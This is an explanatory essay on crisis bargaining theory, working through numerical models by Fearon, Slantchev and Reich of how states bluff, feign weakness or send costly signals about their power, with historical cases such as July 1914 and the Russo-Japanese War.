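# Feigning Weakness and Bluffing Strength: How States Misstate Their Power in Crises and in AI

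## What do rivals not know about each other's power, and why can they not simply ask?

Crisis bargaining is the branch of international relations theory that studies disputes in which either side could use force. For example, when two governments want the same territory, each compares what it could get by negotiating with what it could get by fighting. That comparison depends heavily on what each believes about the other's power, and states often try to shape that belief by misstating their own. A weak state may bluff, claiming strength to win concessions. A strong state may act weak so that its rival relaxes, which *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) calls a feint, or sandbagging.

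The theory began with the study of armies and crises such as that of July 1914. Governments and companies now make similar claims about national progress in artificial intelligence, which outsiders also struggle to check. In both settings, the models start from the fact that war brings losses to every side, including the winner.

### Why some peaceful division is better for both than war

If both sides know beforehand that fighting will bring losses, why do they not agree on something close to the expected result and keep what the war would destroy? In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that most standard explanations do not address this question. For instance, saying that a war's expected benefits exceeded its costs does not explain why the two sides did not reach a deal that would have been better still.

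Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A has a 0.4 chance of winning everything, and the war costs each side 0.1. A's war payoff, meaning what it expects from fighting, is 0.4 minus 0.1, or 0.3. B has a 0.6 chance of winning, so its war payoff is 0.5. A should prefer any division that gives it more than 0.3 to war, and B should prefer any that gives A less than 0.5. Both are better off than at war with any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.5. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width, 0.2, equals the combined cost of fighting. More generally, if A wins with chance p, the range runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs.

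Fearon measures a state's "costs" of war relative to the value it places on the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has high costs even if the war would do it little damage. Costs in this sense therefore reflect a state's willingness to fight.

The result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability that each side would win, even if neither side knows it. Leaders must not like risk for its own sake. And the two sides must be able to divide the prize. This last assumption looks like the weakest, because some prizes are hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, was set off by a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon replies that states can usually make up the difference with money or with concessions on other issues. When they fail to, he suspects the cause is domestic politics more than the nature of the prize.

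### Private information and the reason to misrepresent it

There is nearly always a range of deals that would leave both sides better off than war, yet wars still happen. The historian Geoffrey Blainey explains this by the two sides' disagreement about their relative strength. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and each expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize. A will then want at least 0.6 of the prize and B at least 0.5, so no division can satisfy both because their demands add up to more than the whole.

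But how could two rational governments disagree so badly? On a standard definition of rationality, people with the same information reach the same estimate, so the two must know different things. Each has private information, which covers anything a state knows about its own capability or resolve that its rival does not: war plans, the training of its troops, how long its public would put up with a war. (Some of this a state has to find out about itself. As Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026), in *Learning When to Fight*, point out, states pay for secret exercises and weapons tests partly to learn how strong they are.)

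This is still not an explanation, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia.

His answer is that a state wants both to avoid war and to get a good share of the prize, and the second aim gives it a reason to misrepresent what it knows. Scholars usually show this with a take-it-or-leave-it demand, in which one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or fights. Gibilisco and colleagues still treat this set-up as canonical.

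This example uses the same numbers as before. A makes the demand, and B is one of two types, meaning versions of a state that its rival cannot tell apart. Resolved B has war costs of 0.1 and unresolved B has war costs of 0.3, but both have a 0.6 chance of winning. We assume that B gives way when it is indifferent between giving way and fighting.

- If A demands 0.5, both types accept.
- If A demands 0.7, unresolved B accepts, because fighting would also leave it with 0.3. Resolved B fights, and A ends up with its war payoff of 0.3.

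Say A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is unresolved. Demanding 0.7 then brings A 0.54 on average, while the smaller demand brings a certain 0.5. A therefore demands 0.7 and runs a 40% risk of war. A knows these odds, so the gamble is not a mistake in the ordinary sense.

Suppose B speaks first. Resolved B would like to announce its resolve, because if A believed it, A would demand only 0.5 and nobody would fight. Unresolved B would like to make the same announcement, because it would then keep 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.3. Since both types would announce resolve if A believed them, A has no reason to believe the announcement and demands 0.7 regardless. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't directly change either side's payoff and matters only if it changes what the listener believes.

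Fearon proves the general version for this game's equilibria, which are sets of strategies and beliefs in which no player gains by changing its own strategy. In any equilibrium where A does not pick its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B could not speak.

Talk can work if the two sides' interests overlap somewhat. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that talk never works and the view that it generally leads to efficient results. Wolitzky (2024), in an MIT lecture also titled *Cheap Talk*, notes that talk conveys nothing when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. B is in that position, since both of its types want the smaller demand. In a footnote, Fearon allows one exception, which is that a reputation may be worth protecting if states meet often enough in similar disputes.

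The other solution is a costly signal, an act that reveals strength because a weak state would not find it worth the expense or risk. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would hurt a leader at home if the leader broke them. But many such acts are persuasive because they make war more likely, so a state may have to run a real risk of the war it wants to avoid in order to show that it would fight.

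In July 1914, Germany did not believe Russia's warning and did not dare ask Britain directly what it would do. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that his government could not accept military measures against Serbia. Berlin had discounted the warning before it arrived. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, avoided putting pointed questions to Britain because they would have revealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, which he was hiding for fear of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary saw the need for a stronger warning only on 29 July, when backing down had already become harder for Austria and Germany.

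Fearon concedes that this argument cannot explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a deal, because states always have secrets and reasons to mislead rivals about them. The argument shows how war between sensible governments is possible, but predicting when it happens takes more specific models.

### Capability and resolve

The two types of B in the example differed in resolve, their willingness to fight over the dispute. They had the same capability, which is what a state could achieve by force, measured here by its chance of winning. A rival may not know B's resolve or its capability, and both affect B in the same way, since more of either raises the least that B will accept.

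B's resolve and B's capability matter to A in very different ways, because only B's capability affects A's own payoff from war. If B turns out to be more resolved than A thought, A's war payoff is still 0.3. If B turns out to be more capable, so that A's chance of winning is 0.2 rather than 0.4, A's war payoff is only 0.1.

Fey and Ramsay showed in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) that what diplomacy can do depends on whether a state is unsure of its rival's resolve or its capability. In their example of unknown resolve, Britain in the 1930s had a fair idea of German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. In their example of unknown capability, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well it would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

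When only the costs of war are secret, an arbitrator can always keep the peace by proposing a split that matches the known odds, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which both would prefer to war whatever their costs. But more resolved states, those with lower costs of war, get nothing extra for their resolve. Fey and Ramsay prove that if costs can be as low as zero, terms that always secure peace cannot, on average, reward a state for its private costs, because less resolved states would then mimic more resolved ones. When capability is the secret, an arbitrator has no agreed odds to work from, and if the combined costs of war are low enough, no bargaining procedure that leaves states free to refuse can guarantee peace. The proof covers every such procedure, so it is more robust than a result from any single model.

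Many models nevertheless use the word "strong" for both ideas, so readers have to check which one is meant. In *Feigning Weakness* a strong state is one with a better chance of winning. But in *Military Threats* Slantchev uses "weak" for an unresolved state, although he insists elsewhere in the book on keeping willingness apart from capability. Gibilisco and colleagues give a state a single number for strength, then add a setting that determines how far this number raises its chance of victory and how far it lowers its costs.

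It is also unclear how much secret capability matters in practice. If it mattered often, leaders who met a stubborn rival should sometimes have concluded that the rival was militarily stronger than they had thought. Fearon wrote in 1995 that he knew of no clear instance of this in any crisis, although leaders regularly revise their views of a rival's resolve. He suggested that much disagreement about power may arise because wars are hard to predict, so analysts with the same facts reach different answers. This is a reason to be cautious about any claim that states can influence what their rivals think of their capability.

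### Reasons to look stronger and reasons to look weaker

The main reason to overstate power is to get better terms. If B could persuade A that A's chance of winning was 0.2, the most A could safely demand from a resolved B would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

States also have at least three reasons to look weak. A state that looks weak may gain surprise if war comes. It may keep its rival from preparing, for example by arming or mobilising. And it may avoid preventive action, meaning sabotage, sanctions or an attack intended to stop it from becoming stronger. Fearon explains preventive war without relying on secrets. A rising state cannot bind itself to go easy on its rival once it has grown strong, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still can. But the rival must notice the rise in order to act on it.

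Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan had reasons both to reveal its strength and to hide it. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, but the Japanese chief of staff, who had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses in the region, put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Most historians think Japan would have settled for a compromise, and Fearon argues that Russia refused one largely because it believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan would have struggled to correct that belief, because the Russians had no reason to believe a bare statement about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia to stop it.

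Fearon remarked that the theory behind hiding capability had not been worked out, and later work has filled in parts of it. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, found that states have reason to keep each other guessing about their military capacity even though this creates a risk of war. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe a similar trade-off in long peacetime rivalries, where a state can reveal a secret capability for political advantage or hide it to keep it useful in war. They argue that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Slantchev's model includes the incentives to reveal and to conceal strength in a single crisis.

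### Lying, silence and hiding evidence

A state can mislead a rival without saying anything false. In *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), the political scientist John Mearsheimer defines lying as making a statement that one knows or suspects to be false in the hope that others will believe it. He also counts it as lying to arrange true facts in a way that leads the listener to a conclusion the speaker knows is wrong. He defines concealment as withholding information that would weaken one's position.

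A government can conceal its military power in two ways. It can stay silent about how good its army is, which leaves a rival's spies free to find out, or it can hide the evidence from them, for instance by camouflaging troops or testing a weapon where no one can watch. The Japanese army may have hidden evidence before 1904. One historian whom Fearon cites thought that Russian contempt for it might have come from a deliberate policy of secrecy.

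Mearsheimer argues that a buyer and a seller are lying when they misstate the price at which they would walk away, because each means to deceive the other, although some would say this is no lie since everyone expects it. Crisis bargaining is very similar, because a state's payoff from war determines when it would walk away from a deal. By his definition, a false statement about that payoff is therefore a lie, even if such statements are customary.

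He is less convincing on how to guard against concealment. He writes that an audience can always ask whether there is more to know and should expect a truthful reply. That may hold for a public questioning its own government, but a rival in a crisis has no such assurance, for the reasons Fearon gives, and has to rely on what it can see for itself. This makes feigned weakness harder to expose than a verbal bluff, because a bluffing state has to make a claim that may prove false in public, while a strong state can keep quiet and hide the evidence without ever telling a lie.

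## When does a weak state gain by claiming strength?

In the standard account of crisis bargaining, only weak states have a reason to lie about their power, because a strong state gets better terms if its rival knows the truth. Slantchev sums up this account as "Pretending to be weak does not pay," but thinks it is wrong about some strong states.

Announcing strength carries no direct risk, but a large demand may lead the rival to go to war, which is worse for a weak state than for a strong one.

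### A demand as a claim of strength

Suppose a state and its rival dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each side 0.1. This time the state with the secret makes the demand, and the secret is its capability: it would win a war with chance 0.4 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong. The rival either accepts the demand or fights. (Slantchev's own version also lets the rival arm before fighting, which gives some strong states a reason to hide.)

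The rival's war payoff is 0.5 against a weak state and 0.1 against a strong one. A weak state can safely demand 0.5, because the rival can't get more than the remaining 0.5 by fighting. If the rival were sure it faced a strong state, it would concede as much as 0.9.

But if the rival always accepted a demand of 0.9, weak states would make it too, so the rival has to refuse often enough to deter them. A weak state that demands 0.9 gets 0.9 if the rival accepts and its war payoff of 0.3 if the rival refuses. If the rival refuses two times in three, the weak state averages 0.5, the same as it could get safely. If the rival refuses any less often, the weak state will copy the strong one. The demand is still worthwhile for a strong state, which averages 0.77 because its war payoff is 0.7.

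In this honest equilibrium, the rival fights two out of three strong states even though their demand has proved that they are strong. It is willing to fight because fighting and accepting are both worth 0.1 to it.

### How a bluff survives

Now suppose that strong states demand 0.8 and the rival starts out 60% sure that the state is strong. In one equilibrium, weak states also demand 0.8 half the time, and the rival refuses 60% of these demands.

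- Out of 100 such states, 60 are strong and 40 are weak. All of the strong ones and 20 of the weak ones demand 0.8, so three-quarters of high demands come from strong states. Fighting then brings the rival 0.75 × 0.1 plus 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.2, which is exactly what it keeps by accepting.
- A weak state that bluffs gets 0.3 with chance 0.6 and 0.8 with chance 0.4. This averages 0.5, the same as the safe demand.

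This lasts only if weak states are indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, and the rival is indifferent between accepting and refusing a high demand. If weak states bluffed more often, the rival would do better to refuse every high demand, and weak states would no longer gain by bluffing. If they bluffed less often, the rival would accept every high demand, and every weak state would want to bluff.

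| | Honest equilibrium | Bluffing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| High demand | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Weak states that make it | none | half |
| High demands the rival refuses | 67% | 60% |
| Overall risk of war | 40% | 48% |
| Weak state's average payoff | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Strong state's average payoff | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A weak state does well if its bluff succeeds, but on average it gains nothing. Bluffing makes strong states worse off and leads to more wars.

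A weak state gains on average only if the rival already thinks it is probably strong. If the rival started out 80% sure that the state was strong, fighting would bring the rival only 0.18 even if every weak state demanded 0.8. The rival would accept, and every weak state would get 0.8 instead of 0.5. There is a similar threshold in Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, where a challenger can escalate a dispute over something a defender holds. Once the defender is more than 80% sure that the challenger is tough, it gives in, and weak challengers always escalate.

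Bluffing is also easier against a rival that would never choose to fight a strong state. Reich (2022), in *Signaling Strength with Handicaps*, points out that the threat of refusal restrains bluffing only if the rival would be willing to carry it out. If war reduced the rival's payoff by 0.3 in the example, fighting a strong state would leave it with −0.1, so it would rather give up the whole prize. Weak states could then bluff by making the same demands as the strongest states.

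The bluffing equilibrium breaks down if strong states demand more than weak ones. If the rival refused a demand of 0.9 only two times in three, strong states would make that demand, because they would expect to get 0.77 instead of 0.74. Only weak states would still demand 0.8, so the bluff would fail. To prevent this, the rival has to refuse 0.9 at least four times in five, and in Slantchev's version it refuses all larger demands. He finds this artificial and thinks there are good reasons to set the bluffing equilibria aside. He may be right about this model, but a bluff can last as long as something stops strong states from going further than weak ones can, and real crises often have such limits.

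### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways to prove strength besides making a risky demand. A state can sink costs, which means spending something up front that it cannot get back whatever happens. It can also tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down. For example, it can make a public promise that voters would punish it for breaking.

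In Slantchev's lecture notes, a challenger gets 10 for winning the dispute and 0 for leaving things as they are. If escalating lowers a tough challenger's payoff by 5 and a weak one's by 11, the weak one stays out even if it is certain to win. The defender can then safely believe that anyone who escalates is tough, and there is no war. If escalating lowers the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, it can gain 3 by winning, so it starts bluffing again. The signal still helps, because the defender has to resist only 15% of challenges to limit bluffing, compared with 50% when escalating doesn't lower the challenger's payoff.

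This works because escalation hurts the weak challenger more. In the earlier example, a payment that costs both types the same would not help. Being taken for strong raises what a state can get from 0.5 to 0.9, so a payment of 0.4 would be enough to deter weak states from bluffing. But a strong state that paid it would be left with 0.5, no more than the safe demand would have given it. The two types differ only in how well they would do in a war, and burning money in peacetime does not reveal that. Sunk costs are better at showing resolve, since a state that cares more about the prize will pay more to get it.

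Tying hands can change whether a weak state would fight. In the same lecture notes, the challenger loses 10 by backing down and a weak challenger loses 12 by going to war, so a weak challenger backs down if the defender resists. If a public promise raises the loss from backing down to 16, the weak challenger will fight. Its threat is then no longer a bluff, and a defender that would rather concede than fight will give in.

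Fearon finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands creates a greater risk of war because the defender may prefer war to conceding. In Slantchev's numerical example, if the challenger thinks there is a one-in-three chance of this, weak and strong challengers both still escalate. One crisis in three then ends in war, sometimes with a weak challenger that wishes it had not escalated. Tying hands also fails if the rival does not notice the promise or does not believe that voters would punish a leader for breaking it.

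States may tie their hands less often than theorists have supposed. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that states have avoided it both during and since the Cold War because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. *Untying Hands* (2022) found in experiments that a counterthreat or reassurance from a rival can reduce public disapproval of backing down.

In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), sunk costs and tied hands made a threat more credible when the costs were high, but worked no better than a costless signal when the costs were low. A low cost did make the threat more credible if the state bore it up front and could recover it later by carrying out the threat.

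In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and he admits that this is a puzzle, since real leaders sometimes do. With tied hands, the reason is that a determined leader can set the penalty for backing down as high as necessary and never incurs it, because the rival gives in first, while unresolved leaders cannot match that penalty. In Fearon's earlier model, in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), the penalty has a fixed size, and some unresolved defenders make a show of force and then back down when the challenger goes ahead.

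### Mobilisation

Mobilising an army sinks costs, because the state has to pay for it whatever happens. It also ties hands, because a state that is readier for war has less reason to back down. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled both effects together and found that bluffing becomes possible again.

In Slantchev's model, a defender holds some territory and decides how large a force to raise. A challenger then decides whether to mobilise against it. The challenger's resolve, meaning how much it values the territory, is secret and lies between 0 and 1. In the first numerical example, war would cost the challenger 0.35, and the defender raises a force costing only 0.07. A mobilisation costing 0.33 is enough to make the defender give up the territory, so every challenger that values it at more than 0.33 mobilises.

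Challengers with valuations between 0.33 and 0.42 are bluffing, since they would back down if the defender resisted. They make up 9% of all possible challengers and 13% of those that mobilise. The defender gives in anyway, because the other 87% would fight and the mobilisation has already worsened its prospects in a war. It could have kept the bluffers out by spending about 0.28 at the start, but the extra force would have cost more than it was worth.

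In the second example, war costs the challenger only 0.01. The defender then raises a much larger force, at a cost of 0.25, and a challenger would have to spend 0.50 to make it give in. A bluffer would not spend that much, so every challenger that mobilises is willing to fight, and the overall risk of war rises from zero to 19%. In this model, states bluff only when war would be costly for them and their rival is sure to concede.

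In Slantchev's model, the rival never calls such a bluff, so it never discovers it. Slantchev suspects that this is because only one side in the model has a secret, and that bluffers would sometimes meet resistance if both did. But some real bluffs do go unchallenged. When Germany sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French let them stay because they thought resisting would probably mean war. Slantchev notes in *Military Threats* that Hitler would not have fought if they had resisted. A state may avoid lying because it wants to be believed in future, but this concern restrains it less when nobody is likely to expose the bluff.

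Mobilisation can also work where a public promise cannot, because it lowers the rival's payoff from war and may lead a rival that would have fought to concede. But it is expensive, and a state that is unsure of its rival may try to save money, mobilise too little and end up at war. The money is not wasted if deterrence fails, however, and a Purdue University dissertation, *Signaling or Safeguarding*, argues that this can make mobilising a better choice than tying hands.

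### Handicaps

Tied hands and mobilisation mostly show a rival how willing a state is to fight. Reich proposes a signal of how well it would fight. A state can reduce its own combat strength, or hold some of it back, to show that it expects to win anyway. This works if the handicap hurts weak states more than strong ones.

The earlier example shows how, with some invented numbers. Suppose a handicap lowers a strong state's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.78 and a weak state's from 0.4 to 0.2. A strong state can now demand at most 0.88. A weak state that copied it would get only 0.1 from war, so the rival has to refuse just under half of these demands, down from two-thirds. The strong state's average payoff rises from 0.77 to 0.78. In Reich's model, which has many levels of strength, stronger states adopt larger handicaps. The rival is more likely to back down when the handicap is larger,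 but it must still fight sometimes or weak states would copy the signal.

Reich's historical case is Abraham Lincoln's delay of the Emancipation Proclamation during the American Civil War. In July 1862, after the Union army had failed to take Richmond, Lincoln told his cabinet that he meant to declare the slaves in Confederate territory free, which he by then saw as a military necessity. Britain and France were looking for a chance to intervene on the Confederate side, and Secretary of State William Seward warned that they would see a proclamation issued straight after a defeat as an act of desperation. Lincoln waited until the Union had won at Antietam. In Reich's reading, he postponed a measure that would have hurt the Confederacy to show that the Union could win without it.

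The case is good evidence that leaders sometimes reason this way, but weaker evidence that the signal works. The battle itself helped keep Britain out, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the delay. When the proclamation came, British newspapers still mocked it as "Lincoln's last card", and two senior ministers renewed their calls for action.

A handicap lowers a state's chance of winning if war comes anyway. It fails as a signal if weak states can bear it as easily as strong ones, and it may backfire if the rival mistakes restraint for inability.

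### What silence is taken to mean

All these signals work because a weak state will not always copy a strong one. A rival can therefore also learn something when a state sends no signal. In the bluffing example, a demand of 0.8 raises the rival's belief that the state is strong only from 60% to 75%, because some weak states make it too. The rival learns more from a demand of 0.5, which proves that the state is weak because no strong state would ask for so little.

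On the standard account, a strong state has every reason to prove its strength, at least if it has nothing to gain from surprise. If it could have sent a costly signal and did not, its rival should conclude that it is weak. Reich disagrees in later work on what he calls dynamic screening. He predicts that resolved states will not bother with sunk costs or public promises, so rivals will see a state that invests in them as hesitant.

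## Why would a strong state pretend to be weak before a war?

A strong state may send no signal of its strength because a rival that expects an easy war will prepare less for it. Revealing its strength would get the state better terms in negotiations, but it would face a better-prepared rival if talks failed. Slantchev built his 2010 model around this trade-off, partly to explain why China entered the Korean War in secret when an open move might have deterred the United States.

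Most earlier models of crisis bargaining leave out this conflict of incentives because they fix each side's chance of winning before anyone makes a demand. In those models, a rival that learns it is facing a strong state will concede more, but it cannot improve its chance of winning. In Slantchev's model, the rival can use what it learned during talks to prepare for war after they break down.

### When arming is worth the cost

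The game has three steps. First, the state, which privately knows whether it is weak or strong, demands a share of a prize worth 1. Its rival then accepts or refuses. If the rival refuses, there will be a war, but first the rival chooses whether to fight with the forces it has or to arm, which means paying for more. When it makes this choice, it can judge the state's strength only from its prior belief and the size of the demand.

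In the first example, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and arming reduces the rival's payoff by another 0.1. The rival initially believes there is a 50% chance that the state is strong. The state's chance of winning depends on its type and on whether the rival arms.

| | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state's chance of winning | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Strong state's chance of winning | 0.8 | 0.6 |

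Arming raises the rival's chance of winning by 0.05 against a weak state, which is less than arming costs, and by 0.2 against a strong one, which is more. The model depends on the assumption that arming is worth its cost only against a strong opponent.

Let q be the rival's belief that the state is strong. On average, arming improves its chances by 0.2q + 0.05(1 − q). This is more than the cost of 0.1 when q is above one third, so the rival arms if its belief is above one third and fights unprepared if it is below. Slantchev writes w and s for the chances of the weak and strong types, with the subscript n if the rival has not armed and a if it has, and k₂ for the cost of arming. The general threshold is then:

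qₐ = (k₂ − (wₙ − wₐ)) / ((sₙ − sₐ) − (wₙ − wₐ))

A strong state's payoff from war is 0.7 against an unprepared rival and 0.5 against an armed one. If war comes, it would much rather the rival had thought a strong opponent too unlikely to justify arming.

### A low demand that the rival accepts

If the rival is sure that the state is weak, it will accept a demand of up to 0.5. If it is sure that the state is strong, it will accept up to 0.8, because it would arm before fighting and end up with 0.2. If it believes there is exactly a one-in-three chance that the state is strong, war would bring it 0.367 whether or not it armed, so it will accept up to 0.633. This is the largest demand a state can make without the rival arming if it refuses.

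In the feint equilibrium, every weak state demands 0.633 and so do half of the strong ones. Out of 100 states, 50 are weak and 50 are strong, so 75 make the low demand and 25 of those are strong. The rival's belief on hearing the demand is therefore one third, just low enough for it not to arm. If any more strong states made the low demand, the rival would arm before fighting. In general, with a prior belief of p, the chance that a strong state feigns weakness is:

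φ = (1 − p)qₐ / (p(1 − qₐ))

The other half of the strong states demand 0.8. This proves that they are strong, because no weak state demands that much, but the rival still refuses 56% of the time and arms before fighting. A strong state that demands 0.8 therefore gets it 44% of the time and otherwise gets its war payoff of 0.5. Its average payoff is 0.633, the same as from the low demand, so it is willing to make either. A weak state that demanded 0.8 would average only 0.49, because it would do badly in a war against an armed rival.

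Weak states benefit from this arrangement without deceiving anyone. If the rival knew they were weak, they could demand only 0.5. They get 0.633 because the rival suspects that some of the states making the same demand are strong.

In this example the rival always accepts the low demand, so strong states never launch a surprise attack. They feign weakness to avoid the risk that comes with a high demand. In other versions of the equilibrium, the rival sometimes refuses the low demand. Strong states would do better in those versions, because they would get 0.7 by fighting an unprepared rival, but weak states would do worse.

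### A low demand that a strong state hopes the rival will refuse

Some strong states benefit from making the low demand only if the rival might refuse it. In the second example, a weak state has a 30% chance of winning against an unprepared rival and a 25% chance against an armed one. A strong state's chances are 90% and 70%. Arming reduces the rival's payoff by 0.08, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The rival again starts out believing that the state is equally likely to be weak or strong.

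The rival now arms if it puts the chance that the state is strong above one fifth. Only a quarter of strong states can feign weakness if that estimate is to stay at one fifth. The low demand is 0.52 and the high demand is 0.88.

A strong state would get 0.6 by fighting an armed rival and 0.8 by fighting an unprepared one. If the rival accepts a demand of 0.52, the strong state gets less than it would from either war. It therefore makes this demand hoping that the rival will refuse and go to war unprepared. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into fighting.

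The chance of refusal has to satisfy both types:

- A strong state can always get 0.6 by demanding so much that the rival is certain to refuse and arm. The low demand must do at least as well, which means the rival has to refuse it at least 29% of the time.
- A weak state does not want a war and can safely demand 0.4 instead. It will risk demanding 0.52 only if the rival refuses no more than 37.5% of the time.

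The model allows any chance of refusal between these limits and gives no basis for choosing one. The rival refuses the high demand at least 91% of the time. The overall risk of war is between 55% and 58%, compared with 14% in the first example.

The rival can reasonably refuse the low demand, because war gives it 0.48 on average, the same as it would have kept by accepting. Four times out of five it is facing a weak state and gets 0.6 from the war, and the fifth time it is facing a strong state and gets nothing.

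### How often strong states feign weakness

In the model, states feign weakness less often when a surprised rival would do worse, contrary to what one might expect. Changing one number at a time in the first example shows this.

| Change to the first example | Rival arms if its belief is above | Low demand | Strong states that feign weakness | High demands the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
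| None | 33% | 0.633 | 50% | 56% |
| Strong state beats an unprepared rival with chance 0.9 | 20% | 0.600 | 25% | 67% |
| Strong state beats an armed rival with chance 0.62 | 38% | 0.654 | 63% | 55% |
| Arming costs the rival 0.08 | 20% | 0.580 | 25% | 71% |
| Arming costs the rival 0.12 | 47% | 0.687 | 88% | 42% |
| Rival starts out 60% sure that the state is strong | 33% | 0.633 | 33% | 56% |

If a strong state's chance of beating an unprepared rival rises from 0.8 to 0.9, it gains more from successful deception. But the rival also has more to lose by being unprepared, so it arms on weaker suspicion. Fewer strong states can then make the low demand without causing the rival to arm, and the low demand itself has to be smaller. The more effective surprise attack therefore lowers the strong state's average payoff from 0.633 to 0.6.

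The better a strong state does against an armed rival, the more often it feigns weakness, because arming helps the rival less. If arming costs more, the rival needs to be surer that it is facing a strong state before it arms. At a cost of 0.12, seven out of eight strong states can pass as weak, and at 0.125 they all can. A state should therefore find it easier to look weak to a rival that would have to make large sacrifices to mobilise than to one that would not.

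The last row of the table shows that feints become less likely as the rival becomes more pessimistic. Slantchev writes the opposite in the published article, but his formula gives the result in the table. If more states are strong to begin with, a smaller share of them can make the low demand before the rival's belief passes the threshold.

A lower cost of arming can also rule out the kind of feint in the second example. If that cost falls from 0.08 to 0.07, the low demand shrinks to 0.48. Strong states would then make the low demand only if the rival refused it at least 37.5% of the time, but weak states would tolerate refusal no more than 29% of the time. Weak states would return to the safe demand of 0.4, so strong states could no longer pass as weak by making the low demand. Slantchev shows that this can also happen if a strong state becomes too dangerous to an unprepared rival.

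### Choosing between equilibria

The model has several equilibria, so it does not by itself show that strong states will feign weakness. Slantchev compares the feint equilibrium with an honest one, in which each type always makes its own demand, and with the bluffing equilibria that he considers artificial. He prefers the feint equilibrium to the honest one partly because it gives the state a higher expected payoff.

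A strong state in the first example has a better reason to feign weakness, because honesty is not an equilibrium there. Suppose weak states demanded 0.5 and strong states demanded 0.8. To stop weak states from copying the strong ones, the rival would have to refuse at least 55% of the high demands, which would leave strong states with an average of about 0.64. Now suppose a strong state demanded 0.62 instead. The rival would have to refuse this at least 37.5% of the time, or weak states would demand it too. But the rival would refuse only if it thought the state was probably weak, and in that case it would not arm. The strong state would then average 0.65, so it would demand 0.62 rather than 0.8. The same incentive rules out the bluffing equilibria in this example.

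In another equilibrium, every state, weak or strong, demands 0.675. The rival accepts because it would get no more by arming and fighting, but it refuses any larger demand. There is no war, both types of state get more than in the feint equilibrium, and the rival does equally well on average. Slantchev compares only equilibria in which strong states reveal themselves at least some of the time. Strong states never reveal themselves in this one, but his argument from higher payoffs would favour it.

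The model therefore gives stronger support to the claim that strong states may hide their strength than to any estimate of how often they do so. The 50% in the first example depends on which equilibrium the two sides expect each other to play.

### When both sides choose how hard to fight

The chances of winning in these examples are assumed, and the state with the secret has no decision to make once the rival refuses. Slantchev relaxes both limits in a fuller version of the model. In a war, each side chooses how much effort to make, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A strong state is one that can produce the same effort with less sacrifice.

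Slantchev's 2008 slides on the model give a numerical example of how a strong state gains when its rival doubts its strength. Each unit of effort costs a weak state 1, a strong state 0.25 and the rival 0.2. If the rival is sure it faces a strong state, it puts in 1.23 units, and the strong state has a 0.44 chance of winning. If the rival is only 41% sure, it puts in 0.79 units, and the strong state's chance of winning rises to 0.55. The strong state's war payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.31.

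In the second of these wars, the strong state puts its chance of winning at 0.55, and the rival puts its own at 0.71. These add up to well over 1, which is the kind of disagreement that Blainey blamed for wars. Both sides reason correctly from what they know, but the strong state has caused the disagreement on purpose.

In the slides, the rival's strength is secret too, and each side starts out 70% sure that the other is strong. A strong state feigns weakness 30% of the time by demanding 0.45, which the rival refuses 27% of the time. Otherwise it demands 0.91, which the rival refuses 70% of the time. The strong state would rather have the 0.45 than fight, but if it has to fight, its rival will be less prepared than if it had demanded 0.91. This example is closer to Slantchev's account of the dilemma than either of the simpler ones, because the strong state prefers a deal and surprise helps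 it if bargaining fails.

In the published version of the fuller model, where only one side has a secret, a strong state cannot lure its rival into war as in the second example, because weak states will not run the risk that the lure requires. Slantchev suspects this result comes from the particular formula he used for the chance of winning, but he does not prove it. The case for luring is therefore weaker than the case for feigning weakness to avoid a risky demand.

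### Silence and false optimism

Slantchev draws three implications. The first is that a rival can't safely conclude from the lack of a costly signal that a state is weak, though the lack of one is still some evidence of weakness. In the first example, a low demand lowers the rival's belief that the state is strong from 50% to 33%, and in the second, to 20%. On the standard account, that belief would have fallen to zero.

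He suggests this could explain why states sometimes keep defensive alliances secret. A secret alliance can't deter an attack. But a public one might lead the adversary to arm or find allies of its own, so a state that thinks war is likely may prefer to keep its ally's help a surprise.

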